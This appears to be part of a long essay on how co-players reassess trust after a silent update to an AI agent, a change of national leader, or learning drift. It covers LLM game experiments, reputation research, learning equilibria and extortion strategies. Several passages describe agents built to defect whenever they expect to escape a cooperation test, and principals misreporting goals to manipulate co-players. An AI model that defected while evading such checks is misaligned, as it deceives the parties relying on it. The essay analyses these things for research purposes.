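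The argument depends mostly on the last assumption, though. An owner who wanted to exploit a co-player might rewrite the agent's system prompt or install a more aggressive model. The test could detect that change too, but it would not show whether the owner had wanted the agent to defect. The owner may not even have chosen the change. According to Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, modified system prompts reached users of the Grok chatbot on X in three incidents in 2025, two of which were blamed on rogue employees.

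### How language models respond when a co-player stops cooperating

In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) tested how a language-model agent reacts to a sudden defection. Two agents based on Google's Gemini Pro each chose how much to produce, and each earned its own output multiplied by the difference between 15 and their total output. Both began at 5, the equilibrium of the one-round game. By round 5 they had cut production to 3.75 each, which maximises their joint payoff.

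In round 6 the experimenters set one agent's output to 5.625, the most profitable defection for a single round. The other agent responded with 5. In round 7 they set the first agent's output to 2.5, as a concession, and the other returned to 3.75. (The paper pairs each imposed output with a response in the same round, although the players were supposed to choose simultaneously.)

The agent's first response, an output of 5, earned only about 0.1 points less than the most profitable reply to 5.625, which is about 4.69. The agent clearly stopped cooperating, but it gave up almost nothing to punish, so this is weaker evidence for the tit-for-tat retaliation that Yao and colleagues describe than their data provide for forgiveness. When the agent answered 2.5 with 3.75, it gave up about 6 points compared with the selfish reply of 6.25.

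This was one reported sequence with one kind of model, and the agents' instructions may have influenced it. The sample prompt for the paper's other game included an instruction to punish a co-player that exploited them. If the agents in this game received similar instructions, their response partly shows that they could follow instructions.

In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025) came closer to replacing a co-player. They had language models play repeated prisoner's dilemmas against hand-written strategies, and swapped one strategy for another partway through. When a defecting strategy replaced a cooperative one, the models' cooperation fell sharply, by about 20 per cent, then slowly recovered. Singh and colleagues interpret this as a reaction to betrayal.

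The paper's comparison of the models with people is too inconsistent to rely on, and only ten people took part. The results table gives an average recovery time of 3.7 rounds for the models and 5.4 for people, but the introduction states that the models adapted more slowly. The paper also concludes that people cooperated more in the long run, but the table shows that they cooperated slightly less after a switch.

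Memory may affect how long the damage lasts. *The Memory Curse* (2026) found that language-model agents in its reasoning experiments typically cooperated most when they could see only a short history, up to about five rounds. Longer histories seemed to slow the recovery of trust. The paper did not study updates, but its results suggest that after a developer replaces a faulty version with the earlier one, a co-player with a long memory may still distrust the restored version because of the faulty one's defections.

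In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated considerably more with a fixed partner than when the experimenters openly shuffled the partners. Most of the small open models either cooperated at a high rate in both conditions or cooperated more with shuffled partners. Such models might cooperate more readily with an agent identified as new, but a silent update gives them no reason to treat the agent as new.

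None of these experiments updated or replaced a language-model agent under the same name during a game and then measured how its co-player responded. It is plausible that co-players retaliate after a real update, because deployed models change without notice and language-model agents can withdraw cooperation after an imposed defection. But this is an inference from two separate findings, and nobody seems to have observed the whole sequence.

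### Version numbers, notice and trial periods

A version number would help a co-player most if it changed with the system prompt, tools, memory settings and amount of reasoning as well as the weights. A label for the model alone would not have revealed any of the three changes to Claude Code in 2026. Even with a fuller label, the co-player would have to trust the provider, who could still serve a different model under an old name, as Together AI did with its redirect. Some methods can verify which model produced an answer, but they need the provider's cooperation or take too much computing time for ordinary use.

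Advance notice also has to reach whoever deals with the agent. Anthropic explained the lower reasoning default to Claude Code's users in a message inside the product. If one of those users had been running a negotiating agent, the other company in the negotiation would not have seen the message. After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates, but a developer usually doesn't know whom its customers' agents deal with, so the customers would have to pass the notice on to those parties.

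An owner's announcement before a change is better evidence than an explanation after a defection, because the owner can invent the explanation to fit what happened. But nobody can announce a serving fault in advance, so co-players that excused only changes announced beforehand would retaliate against agents affected by faults like those of 2025.

A can also abuse advance notice. Suppose B excuses any defection in the five rounds after an announced update. In the prisoner's dilemma, A can announce an update every month and defect for the next five rounds. Each time, A gains 10 more points than it would by cooperating, and B loses 15. B could catch a false announcement by testing whether A's model had changed. But A could run one more training step on the model, truthfully report an update, and still order its agent to defect.

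A better check would be to give the old and new versions the same game history and instructions. If the old version cooperates and the new one defects, the update probably caused the difference. The owner would have to keep the old version and have a third party that both sides trust run the comparison. Even a clear result wouldn't rule out that the owner chose the new version because it defects.

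B can also make false excuses unprofitable without finding out what caused the defection. If A must accept one retaliation for every defection it blames on an update, as in contrite tit-for-tat, then defecting and lying about the cause leaves A one point worse off than cooperating. An honest A loses the same point in restoring cooperation.

OpenAI promised optional early testing for some updates, and Anthropic promised longer testing and gradual rollouts for changes that might make its agent less capable. These measures can catch faults before most users encounter them. But during a gradual rollout, some agents with the same name run the old version and others run the new one, so a co-player can't safely apply what it learns about one agent to another.

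The two sides can also run their own trial after an update by keeping exchanges small for a while. Nine cooperative rounds in a row would be good evidence that the new version cooperates more than 70 per cent of the time, since an agent with exactly that rate would cooperate in all nine rounds only 4 per cent of the time. This assumes that the agent will behave the same way after the trial, but an exploiter that knew the trial's length could cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth.

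## How do states reassess a rival after a change of leader?

A new leader can also change a state's policy while the state keeps its name. Unlike a silent update to an AI agent, a change of leader is usually public. Much of what shaped the old policy stays in place, including the army, the institutions and the country's interests. A rival's old predictions therefore become unreliable where they depended on the former leader, but remain useful where they depended on these other factors.

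Political scientists treat this as a question about reputation, which is a belief about an actor based on its past behaviour. They mostly study reputations for resolve, or willingness to stand firm in a dispute. In 1982 Robert Jervis asked whether a president who acts boldly leads other states to expect the same of his successors, and found no answer in theory or evidence. Renshon, Dafoe and Huth took up the question in *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics* (2018). They estimate that 69 per cent of the main works on reputation in international relations attach it to the country and 21 per cent to the leader.

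### How much trust should survive a replacement?

Suppose state B thinks there is a 0.99 probability that the leader of state A is trustworthy. In each period there is a probability r that someone else takes over. If B can't see whether this has happened, then

next trust = (1 − r) × current trust + r × trust in an unknown successor.

If r is 0.1 and B would give an unknown successor a probability of 0.5, its trust falls from 0.99 to 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.941. If B sees a replacement, its trust falls to 0.5 at once. If B learns nothing about A for ten periods, its trust falls to 0.67, although A has done nothing wrong.

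These differences matter most after an agreement is broken. Suppose a trustworthy leader breaks an agreement by accident in 5 per cent of periods, and an untrustworthy leader breaks it in half of them. The table shows B's trust after one broken agreement.

| What B knows about A's leader | Trust before | Trust after |
|---|---|---|
| The same leader is in office | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| A replacement is possible but hidden | 0.941 | 0.61 |
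| An unknown successor has taken over | 0.50 | 0.09 |

B would excuse the old leader but condemn the new one for the same act. B could do this without prejudice, because it has no record of the new leader's conduct that would make an accident the more likely explanation. The new leader would have to keep the agreement for eight periods to earn the trust the old leader had, even if B knew that the leader had not been replaced again.

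By starting at 0.5, B treats the successor as a stranger. If courts, ministries and voters would constrain any leader of A, B might start at 0.9 instead, and a single broken agreement would then lower its trust only to 0.47. B therefore has to judge how much of A's good record under the old leader was due to that leader.

### When nobody sees the change

A government's character can change without a visible change of leader. *Public trust and government betrayal* (Phelan, 2006) models this with a government and the households it taxes. In each period, households decide whether to produce goods, and the government then either takes a fixed tax or confiscates everything. A trustworthy government always keeps to the tax, while an opportunistic one does whatever benefits it most. Either kind may turn into the other without households seeing it, but they know that any government that confiscates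 is opportunistic.

Suppose goods worth 1 cost 0.4 to make and the tax is 20 per cent, so producing is worthwhile if the chance of confiscation is at most one half. Each kind of government has a 1 per cent chance per period of turning into the other, and the government values next period's income at 90 per cent of this period's. Phelan's equations then give the following recovery after a confiscation.

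| Quiet periods since the last confiscation | Belief that the government is trustworthy | Households producing | Chance of confiscation now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 21% | 50% |
| 1 | 3% | 41% | 50% |
| 2 | 7% | 58% | 50% |
| 3 | 14% | 74% | 50% |
| 4 | 29% | 87% | 50% |
| 5 | 58% | 100% | 42% |
| 6 or more | 99% | 100% | 1% |

At first, an opportunistic government randomly chooses whether to confiscate. If households expected it to confiscate every time, a single honest period would give it an excellent reputation at little cost. If they expected it never to confiscate, it would lose nothing by confiscating. Once every household is producing, it has no more trust to gain and always confiscates. If a government doesn't confiscate at that point, households' belief that it is trustworthy therefore jumps to 99 per cent.

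Any betrayal after six quiet periods therefore comes from a government that has just turned opportunistic. An observer who assumed fixed types would wrongly conclude that the government had been pretending all along. After fewer quiet periods, that conclusion would often be right.

Even a very small chance of hidden change has this effect. If types were permanent, a patient enough opportunistic government would imitate a trustworthy one forever. Phelan's result applies when both sides' behaviour depends only on the current level of trust. Other equilibria exist if behaviour can depend on more of the history. Phelan also notes that real trust sometimes falls before any betrayal, such as when a fiscal crisis approaches. The model doesn't capture this.

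### Do people attach reputations to leaders or to states?

Renshon and colleagues argue that a reputation should attach to whoever has the most influence over the decision. They tested this in 2014 with 1,804 people recruited online in the United States, who read about a territorial dispute between countries A and B. The experimenters randomly varied whether A had stood firm or backed down in earlier disputes, whether the same leader had been in charge then, and whether A's leader had "complete" or "very little" control over foreign policy. They also varied A's military power. Participants then estimated how likely A was to back down this time.

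People thought a state had an 80 per cent chance of standing firm if it had done so in earlier disputes, and a 35 per cent chance if it had backed down. This gap of 45 points was about the same whether the state was stronger or weaker than its opponent. If the state had changed leaders since the earlier disputes, the gap was still 35 points. When leaders had complete control, the gap was 51 points under the same leader and 28 under a new one, so more than half of it remained after the leader was replaced. Keeping the same leader widened the gap by about 24 points when the leader had complete control and 16 when the leader had very little.

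A second experiment used a detailed confrontation between the United States and Iran, based on a real war game. Iran's past behaviour shifted estimates by 34 points, from 32 to 66 per cent. Keeping the same leader added 11 points if the leader was influential and 5 if not. (The paper also reports an effect of 38 points under a new leader. That doesn't fit with an overall effect of 34, since the effect under the same leader was larger.)

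The experiments are good evidence that people draw both kinds of inference. They are weaker evidence of how large the effects are in real crises, because participants were told plainly who had done what and how much power the leader had, while officials would have to work this out for themselves. *Reputations for Resolve and Higher-Order Beliefs in Crisis Bargaining* also found, in a survey experiment on people closer to policymaking, that both states and leaders gain reputations. In another study, summarised by the directory Women Also Know Stuff, Danielle Lupton found that resolute behaviour had more consistent effects at the level of leaders than of states.

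A new leader's first words and actions may be especially influential. Lupton's chapter *How Leader-Specific Reputations Form and Change across Repeated Interactions* reports a survey experiment in which participants followed a leader through several hypothetical encounters. The leader's statements created expectations that affected how participants judged later conduct, and participants' early impressions were strongly related to their later ones. A successor who promises continuity and then adjusts policy may therefore look worse than one who promised nothing, although the experiment measured judgements of resolve, not honesty. Lupton's *Reputation for Resolve* combines such experiments with a study of how the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev assessed Presidents Eisenhower and Kennedy.

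A threat can also affect the person who makes it. Tingley and Walter ran laboratory games for money in which defenders could send threats that cost them nothing. The threats deterred opponents in early rounds, but defenders who had sent them became more eager to fight.

### Why rivals test new leaders

Rivals have a reason to test a new leader whose resolve is unknown. Suppose a rival gains 4 points if the leader gives in to a demand and loses 3 if the leader fights. The rival gains on average by making the demand if the chance of a concession is above 43 per cent. It would leave alone a familiar leader who gives in one time in ten, but would test a successor who seemed equally likely to give in or fight.

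The new leader has a reason to fight even if conceding would lose less in a single dispute. If each concession loses 2 points and a fight loses 3, a concession that leads to one more demand of the same kind, also conceded, loses 4 points in total, more than the fight. Some leaders who would prefer to concede therefore act tough, and the rival can't easily distinguish them from leaders who are tough by nature.

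Wolford's *The Turnover Trap* (2007) analyses this problem with a formal model in which successive leaders differ in resolve, each knows only their own, and the outcome of a crisis affects who stays in office. Amanda Licht, in an account from Binghamton University, explains that both leaders would rather avoid a costly conflict, but the rival is tempted to risk one for the chance to force concessions from a weak newcomer.

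According to *Same as the Old Boss?*, by Licht, Cathy Wu and Scott Wolford, a succession creates the trap only if there is enough uncertainty about the new leader's resolve and both sides expect to deal with each other again. Whether both conditions hold depends on the political system and on how the leader came to power. A rival knows more about a long-serving deputy than about an outsider, and a caretaker who will be in office for only a month has little reason to build a reputation.

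Conflict after a succession may also have other causes. *Leadership Turnover, Domestic Constraints, and International Conflict* (2026), which uses evidence from ancient China, proposes that new rulers, however strong, initially face domestic constraints. *Incumbents, successors, and crisis bargaining* (Wolford, 2012) models leaders who can renegotiate the settlements they inherit. In that case, a state has to consider who might come next even when it trusts the leader who signs.

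### Punishing the leader instead of the country

A change of leader can also restore cooperation between states. McGillivray and Smith (2000), in *Trust and Cooperation Through Agent-specific Punishments*, propose that states refuse to cooperate with a leader who has cheated, but resume cooperation as soon as that leader is gone. This gives citizens a reason to remove a leader who cheats, so leaders who want to stay in office have a reason not to.

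With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs from the first section, ordinary grim punishment deters cheating only if players value the next round at least half as much as the present one. Suppose a leader also gets 10 points per round from holding office and loses office for cheating. A leader who values the next round at a sixth of the present one will then cooperate. However, citizens who are that impatient would give up at most 0.4 points to replace a leader who cheats, while citizens who value the next round at nine tenths of the present one would give up as many as 18. The threat of removal therefore works only if citizens are patient or lose very few points by replacing a leader. It improves on ordinary grim punishment only if both countries can remove their leaders.

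Replacing leaders also limits the damage from misreadings. Two grim players with a 1 per cent error rate eventually earn about 1.03 points per round. If citizens instead replace a leader after every apparent defection, losing 5 points each time, each country averages about 2.94. Many of the removed leaders would only have made a mistake, but the countries would keep cooperating.

McGillivray and Smith's main example is Jordan. The Gulf states cut economic ties with it after the Gulf War of 1991 because King Hussein had not enforced sanctions on Iraq. When Hussein died in February 1999, they quickly offered money and trade to his son Abdullah, although McGillivray and Smith saw few if any substantial changes in Jordan's policy. The Gulf states could treat the quarrel as over because the man they blamed had died, even if they did not believe that Jordan's policy had changed.

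Other evidence partly fits the idea that observers attach reputations to whoever has the most influence. *Political Institutions, Coercive Diplomacy, and the Duration of Economic Sanctions* (McGillivray and Stam, 2004) studied 47 cases of sanctions and found that a change of leader strongly affected how long sanctions lasted in non-democracies but made no difference in democracies. *The Impact of Leadership Turnover on Trading Relations Between States* (McGillivray and Smith, 2004) examined trade between pairs of countries and, according to Renshon and colleagues, also found stronger effects under more authoritarian governments.

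Such patterns do not show that rivals are reassessing a reputation, because new leaders may actually change policy. They are more likely to change it when they depend on different domestic supporters than their predecessors did. Democracies tend to be steadier than non-democracies in alliances, votes at the United Nations and sanctions, but both are prone to change in trade. Some relationships seem to survive a change of leader well. In *Arming the new Sheriff in Town*, Mehrl (2025) expected countries with new leaders to order fewer weapons from their previous suppliers, but found no evidence of this in worldwide data on leadership changes and arms orders.

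### Do past actions matter at all?

Some scholars think that reputations of either kind matter little. Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing (1977) found plenty of evidence that leaders worry about their reputations, but little evidence that they judge an opponent's resolve by its behaviour in earlier crises. Daryl Press (2005) concluded that leaders judge a threat by the opponent's power and interests in the present dispute. On this view, a new leader changes a rival's assessment only by changing what the state wants or can do.

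Renshon and colleagues reply that officials rarely write down what everyone present already knows, so the archives understate the role of past behaviour. Past behaviour may also have shaped officials' beliefs about an opponent's interests. Wu and Wolford (2018), in *Leaders, States, and Reputations*, add that actors who expect a bad reputation to hurt them avoid earning one, so the cases that would show the harm are missing from the data. These replies explain why evidence might be hard to find but provide none. The experiments show that people use information about past behaviour when they are given it, but Press's claim is about what leaders do in a crisis.

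Observers also have to decide which evidence to believe. In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), Jervis distinguished signals from indices. Signals, such as promises, are as easy for a dishonest government to send as for an honest one, while indices are evidence that observers believe is hard to fake. Keren Yarhi-Milo, in *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), found that political leaders relied heavily on personal impressions and vivid actions, while intelligence services concentrated on military capabilities. Because a new leader can make a good impression in one meeting but an army takes years to change, political leaders and intelligence services in the same government may reach opposite conclusions about a rival's new leader.

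### Stalin's successors

Soon after Stalin died in March 1953, the new Soviet leaders said they wanted to settle disputes peacefully. Eisenhower asked for deeds as proof, including an armistice in Korea and a treaty restoring Austria's independence. The armistice came that July and the Austrian treaty in 1955.

In March 1956, US officials were still unsure why the Soviet leadership had begun to discredit Stalin. Renshon and colleagues quote the record of a National Security Council meeting that month, in which officials wondered whether Soviet leaders hoped to gain respectability abroad through "a complete break with the past". A later US document noted that Khrushchev did not have Stalin's degree of arbitrary control. If so, predicting Soviet policy depended less on the leader's personal views and more on the party's record than it had under Stalin.

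Historians disagree about whether Washington misjudged the new leadership. Deborah Larson, in *Anatomy of Mistrust* (1997), argues that the two sides missed a chance to reduce tensions after Stalin's death. Sceptics point out that his successors were still competing for power and that Soviet troops put down an uprising in East Germany in June 1953. They doubt that Moscow would have accepted a wider settlement, especially over Germany. Eisenhower's demand for deeds was a reasonable test, but an armistice and a treaty could not settle the question, because Moscow might have agreed to them as part of either a temporary retreat or a lasting change of policy.

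## When is learning itself a defection?

The small learner in the first section ended up with a policy of defection without ever deciding to exploit anyone, but its owner did decide to deploy it. *Efficient learning equilibrium* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2004) treats the choice of a learning algorithm as a move in a game against the people who design the other agents. If this is right, the owner may have defected even though the learner only followed its formula.

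In this learning game, each principal (the person or organisation an agent acts for) picks a learning algorithm before play begins. The algorithms then play an underlying game, such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and each principal receives what its algorithm earns. A pair of algorithms is a learning equilibrium if neither principal could earn more by replacing its algorithm while the other's stays the same. Brafman and Tennenholtz require this to hold for every game the agents might face, because the agents don't know the payoffs at the start.

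Most research on learning in games requires only that algorithms settle on an equilibrium of the underlying game when everyone uses them. Ashlagi, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2012) point out in *Robust Learning Equilibrium* that an algorithm's owner may still gain by switching to a different one. In the second section's leader-and-follower game, for example, two counting algorithms settle on an equilibrium, but the leader's owner more than doubles its payoff by switching to an algorithm that repeats a six-round pattern. This is possible because an equilibrium of the underlying game rules out gains only while the other player's strategy stays fixed, and switching algorithms can change what the other player learns.

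In Brafman and Tennenholtz's algorithm, the players first try every combination of actions on a fixed schedule. In the prisoner's dilemma this takes four rounds, in which one player cooperates twice and then defects twice while the other alternates. They then work out an equilibrium of the one-round game and play it from then on. If one player departs from the plan, the other tries to keep the deviating player's payoff as low as possible. Each player defects twice during the exploration, but neither retaliates because the schedule calls for those moves. Agreeing in advance on when to explore therefore removes one way of misreading a learner, which is to mistake its exploration for defection.

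This algorithm is a learning equilibrium if each player sees the other's actions and payoffs. If the players can't see each other's payoffs, a learning equilibrium may not exist. In Brafman and Tennenholtz's counterexample, the players are in one of two games, and only the second player's payoffs reveal which. The equilibrium payoffs to the first and second players are 1 and 500 in game A, and 6 and 9 in game B. In game B, the second player can act as if it were in game A, which raises its own payoff from 9 to 10 and lowers the first player's from 6 to 1.

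### Cooperation backed by limited punishment

A learning equilibrium need not be cooperative. In the prisoner's dilemma, the algorithm above explores for four rounds and then defects forever. Brafman and Tennenholtz also give a version that maximises the total payoff, with side payments where necessary. Clifton and Riché wanted an equilibrium that serves both principals and forgives departures. The principals first agree on a welfare function, a formula that scores how good each outcome is for the two of them together. The simplest is the sum of their payoffs.

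The agents play in blocks of rounds. If the co-player followed the agreed algorithm throughout the previous block, the agent spends the first part of the new block learning how to raise welfare and the rest using what it has learned. If the co-player departed from it at any point, the agent spends the new block learning and using a policy that holds down the co-player's payoff, then returns to cooperation.

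Clifton and Riché's theorem states that two such agents form a learning equilibrium and reach an outcome where no small change could increase the welfare function. The theorem depends on several strong assumptions. The most demanding is that each agent can verify whether the other's actions match the agreed algorithm. An agent that sees only moves can't do this, so their practical version, L-TFT, uses a statistical test.

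The agents must also know each other's rewards. A later version of the work, *Towards cooperation in learning games* (Clifton and Riché, 2020), calls this perhaps the most restrictive assumption, since an agent could gain by misrepresenting its rewards, much as the second player does in the counterexample above.

The environment must also recover from any state, so that no action has permanent effects. If one delivery firm's defection bankrupts the other, the bankrupt firm has no later block in which to punish it. In the first version of their paper, Clifton and Riché call this requirement perhaps the paper's most important shortcoming. Finally, payoffs are averages over an infinite future, so a loss over any limited period does not change the average.

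The proof also has a gap, because it counts only the cooperative payoff for a deviator during the block in which it defects, even though its co-player keeps cooperating until that block ends. Suppose the blocks are of similar length and an agent alternates between defecting for one block and being punished for the next. With the first section's payoffs, it averages (5 + 1)/2 = 3, the same as by cooperating. If the payoff for mutual defection were 2 instead of 1, it would average 3.5, and the algorithms would not be in equilibrium. Punishing for two blocks instead of one would remove that gain, so the approach can still work, but the length of the punishment has to depend on the payoffs.

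### Two equilibria in one learning game

In Clifton and Riché's prisoner's dilemma, each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. Based on Clifton and Riché's results and those of Foerster and colleagues for two naive learners, the principals face roughly the following choice.

| | Other principal deploys L-TFT | Other principal deploys a naive learner |
|---|---|---|
| Principal deploys L-TFT | −1, −1 | −2, −2 |
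| Principal deploys a naive learner | −2, −2 | −2, −2 |

If both principals deploy L-TFT, either would lose a point by switching to a naive learner, so the pair is a learning equilibrium. But two naive learners are also a learning equilibrium, because a principal that switches alone still gets −2. The threat of punishment keeps principals cooperating once both have chosen L-TFT, but it doesn't lead them to choose it.

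In this table, switching to L-TFT doesn't lower a principal's payoff, so a principal that sees any chance of meeting another L-TFT learner should deploy it. Real punishment does lower the punisher's payoff. In the Coin Game, L-TFT earned very little against a naive learner. If it averaged −2.2 against a naive learner here, a principal would benefit from deploying it only if the other principal had more than a one in six chance of doing the same.

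Clifton and Riché conclude that principals need to coordinate before they deploy their agents. A general promise to cooperate would not be enough. Suppose one possible outcome gives the principals 7 and 1, and another gives them 3 each. The first outcome has the higher sum of payoffs, but the second has the higher product, which is another common welfare function. Agents built on these different functions could each treat the other's sincere attempts to cooperate as defection.

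Principals must also decide how strict to make the test for defection. In the later work, Clifton and Riché let one principal choose the strictness of its L-TFT agent. The other could deploy either L-TFT or an exploiter that simulated the test and defected only when it expected to pass. Over 4,000 rounds, the calculated equilibrium gave the first principal −1.23 per round and the second −1.08, so the option to exploit gave the second principal some advantage. The exact mix of strategies in that equilibrium is unreliable, because the standard errors were as high as 0.1, larger than many of the differences between strategies. Given more time, every pairing settled on mutual cooperation.

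### Committing against a player that adapts

A principal can also gain by deploying an agent that doesn't learn. In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson described extortion strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. One cooperates with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after only the extortioner cooperated, 7/26 after only the co-player cooperated, and 0 after mutual defection. With the first section's payoffs, the extortioner's average payoff is three times as far above 1 as the co-player's, whatever the co-player does.

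The co-player's best reply is always to cooperate, and *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012) notes that this gives the extortioner more than mutual cooperation would. In this example the extortioner averages 3.73 and the co-player 1.91. A co-player that assumes the extortioner's strategy is fixed is correct here, and the extortion works because the co-player best-responds to it. According to Press and Dyson's abstract, quoted in *Extortion and cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012), only a player with a theory of mind about its opponent can do better. Such a player can refuse the unequal terms, as a responder can in the ultimatum game.

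Extortion does less well in a population, where extortioners also meet each other. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) found that the wider class of strategies that includes extortion evolves into less coercive forms. *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) found that generous members of that class, which forgive defection, do best in all but the smallest populations. These population effects do not protect two firms that deal only with each other from extortion.

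#### Learners with no regret

Many learning algorithms have a "no-regret" guarantee, which means that over a long game the learner earns on average almost as much as the best single action would have earned against the moves its co-player made. Brafman and Tennenholtz object that this standard treats the co-player's moves as fixed. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player that cooperates with tit-for-tat for ten rounds earns 30 points, more than the 14 it would get by defecting. But constant defection against ten fixed cooperative moves would have earned 50, so the player has a regret of 20. A no-regret learner in this game must therefore end up defecting in nearly every round, even against a co-player that would reward cooperation.

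Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) asked in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* how much a player can gain by knowing that its co-player learns in this way. Under mild conditions, the player can get almost as much as it would by publicly committing to its best strategy and having the co-player best-respond. It can sometimes get more against learners that favour whichever action has the best total so far. The table slightly simplifies their example.

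| | Learner: Left | Learner: Middle | Learner: Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader: Top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Leader: Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

A leader that commits to a fixed strategy can average at most 0. If it instead plays Top for 500 rounds and Bottom for the next 500, it averages about 0.99. Left has the best total during the first half, so the learner plays it. When the leader switches, Left's small lead disappears within about five rounds and the learner moves to Right. Middle would now earn the learner 1 per round, but its total starts the second half at −500 and catches up only at the end.

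The learner finishes with a total of about 0. No single action would have done better over the whole game, so it has no regret, although Middle would have earned it about 495 more points in the rounds where it played Right. Some algorithms guarantee "no swap regret", meaning the learner could not have gained much by replacing every use of one action with another. Deng and colleagues proved that a leader facing a learner with this guarantee can't beat its best commitment by more than an amount per round that shrinks toward zero as the game gets longer.

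Noise does not reliably protect a learner either. *Noise Shapes the Surplus* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) studies zero-sum games, in which a no-regret guarantee rules out any gain that grows in proportion to the number of rounds. In the paper's analogy of penalty kicks against a goalkeeper who learns, a kicker who repeats one fixed strategy gains at most a constant total. But a kicker who knows the goalkeeper's learning rule and keeps alternating can, under the paper's conditions, gain a total that grows with the square root of the number of kicks, even when the goalkeeper has noisy information and learns more and more slowly. The average gain per kick still shrinks towards zero. Finding the best way to exploit a learner can itself be hard, which is the subject of *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (2025) and *The Complexity of Strategizing Against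 No-Regret Learners* (2026).

#### Giving one's own agent the wrong goal

*How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) showed that a principal can exploit a co-player without designing an algorithm. In the paper's example, two firms use no-regret agents to decide how much to produce. The price is 1 minus total output, and each unit costs 1/2 to make. If both firms tell their agents the true cost, each firm produces 1/6 and earns 1/36.

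If one firm tells its agent that a unit costs only 3/8, the agent produces 1/4. The rival's agent learns to cut its output to 1/8, and the first firm's profit rises to 1/32. When both firms misreport as well as they can, each earns 1/50, less than if both had told the truth. Both agents pursue the goals they were given, so the manipulation can't be detected by studying the learning algorithms alone.

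### The case for blaming the owner, and the case against

An owner who deploys a no-regret learner in a prisoner's dilemma can know from the learner's guarantee alone that it will end up defecting. If the learner starts out cooperative, deploying it has much the same effect as the first section's plan to cooperate for a hundred days and then hold back the trucks. If that plan is a betrayal, it would be odd to excuse the owner because a formula set the date of the change.

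On the other hand, the owner may have wanted only a learner that improves with experience, and a change that leaves a co-player worse off isn't always exploitation. Suppose borrowing a truck is worth 3 points to firm B and lending it costs firm A 1. If A's business picks up and lending the truck comes to cost it 4, not lending raises the firms' joint payoff by a point. A cooperative learner would therefore stop lending, but B would see defection if its model still used the old cost. B can't simply take A's word for the new cost, because A could gain by exaggerating it.

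A learner may also be correcting a mistake. Ashlagi and colleagues show that some learning equilibria stop being equilibria after one. In their example, two algorithms earn an average of 3 each, but if both make the same wrong move in the first round, they earn 0 forever. In one of the two games they might be playing, a player could then do better by abandoning its algorithm. Ashlagi and colleagues therefore define a robust learning equilibrium, in which each player still does best by following its algorithm after any limited period of failure. They found such algorithms for repeated auctions.

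Punishing every update would also discourage useful learning. If each change to A's policy provokes a response that lowers A's score by 4 points, A's owner will block any improvement that would gain A less than 4 points, including those that would help B. Co-players therefore need a way to decide which changes to object to. Four considerations seem relevant: whether the owner could foresee the defection, whether it knew of the harm, whether it had an alternative, and how it responds when the co-player objects.

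#### Foreseeability

In *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues, 2026), two firms in a prisoner's dilemma start out charging a high price most of the time, and each chooses the learning rate of its pricing algorithm. Whatever rates they choose, both algorithms end up charging the low price. The rates affect only how quickly this defection happens, and the firms can predict its timing closely. In the main numerical example, it takes about 1.2 units of time if both learning rates are 1.

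If its rival's learning rate is 1, a firm in that example does best with a rate of about 0.91. Learning more slowly also slows its rival's move to the low price, because undercutting is worth more against a low-price rival than against a high-price one. With the first section's payoffs, undercutting is worth more against a high-price rival, and each firm always prefers to learn faster.

Choosing a learning rate can be a strategic act when a firm can foresee the consequences. But foresight doesn't distinguish a firm that slows its algorithm to prolong high prices from one that speeds it up to exploit its rival, because both foresee the same outcome. The rival foresees it too, so it has little reason to feel betrayed. Foresight counts more heavily against an algorithm's owner when only the owner can see what is coming.

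#### Knowledge of harm

In Kolumbus and Nisan's example, a firm that misreports its costs and understands why it gains can't easily claim not to know that it hurts its rival. If the rival kept producing 1/6, the extra output would lower the firm's own profit. The misreport raises the firm's profit only because the rival's agent responds by producing less, which cuts the rival's profit by 44 per cent, from 1/36 to 1/64.

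But firms in a market normally compete, and here the lower price benefits their customers. Knowingly harming a rival is a defection only if the two had reason to expect restraint from each other. Misreporting doesn't always do harm, either. In another of Kolumbus and Nisan's games, both users are better off when both mislead their agents than when both tell the truth.

#### Available alternatives

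In the learning game above, an owner that deploys a naive learner against L-TFT gets −2, and so does its co-player, when both could have had −1. Because the owner gains nothing from this choice, it looks more like carelessness than exploitation. Against another naive learner, the owner could not have done better by changing only its own choice. Whether deploying a naive learner was reasonable therefore depends on what the other principal deployed, which the owner may not have known.

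The alternative must also be practical. Given L-TFT's limits, an owner today could fairly claim to have no cooperative learner suitable for a complicated task, though that excuse will weaken if better cooperative learners appear.

#### Responsiveness to objection

In Clifton and Riché's later experiments, the exploiter built to defect whenever it could escape detection came to cooperate with L-TFT, probably because it learned to expect punishment. A naive learner, which was not trying to deceive anyone, kept defecting. Judging the agents' motives by their responsiveness would therefore get both wrong. Responsiveness is a better guide to what to do next, since there is no need to keep punishing an agent that has stopped defecting.

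An objection can achieve more when it goes to the agent's owner instead of the agent. If firm B tells firm A that its agent has begun to hold back trucks, A can retrain the agent, switch off its learning, or give evidence that its costs have changed. If A does none of these and keeps profiting, it can no longer say that it did not foresee or know about the harm, and it has at least one alternative, so the learning drift has become A's own choice. B should object before it retaliates, because punishment can teach a learner to defect.
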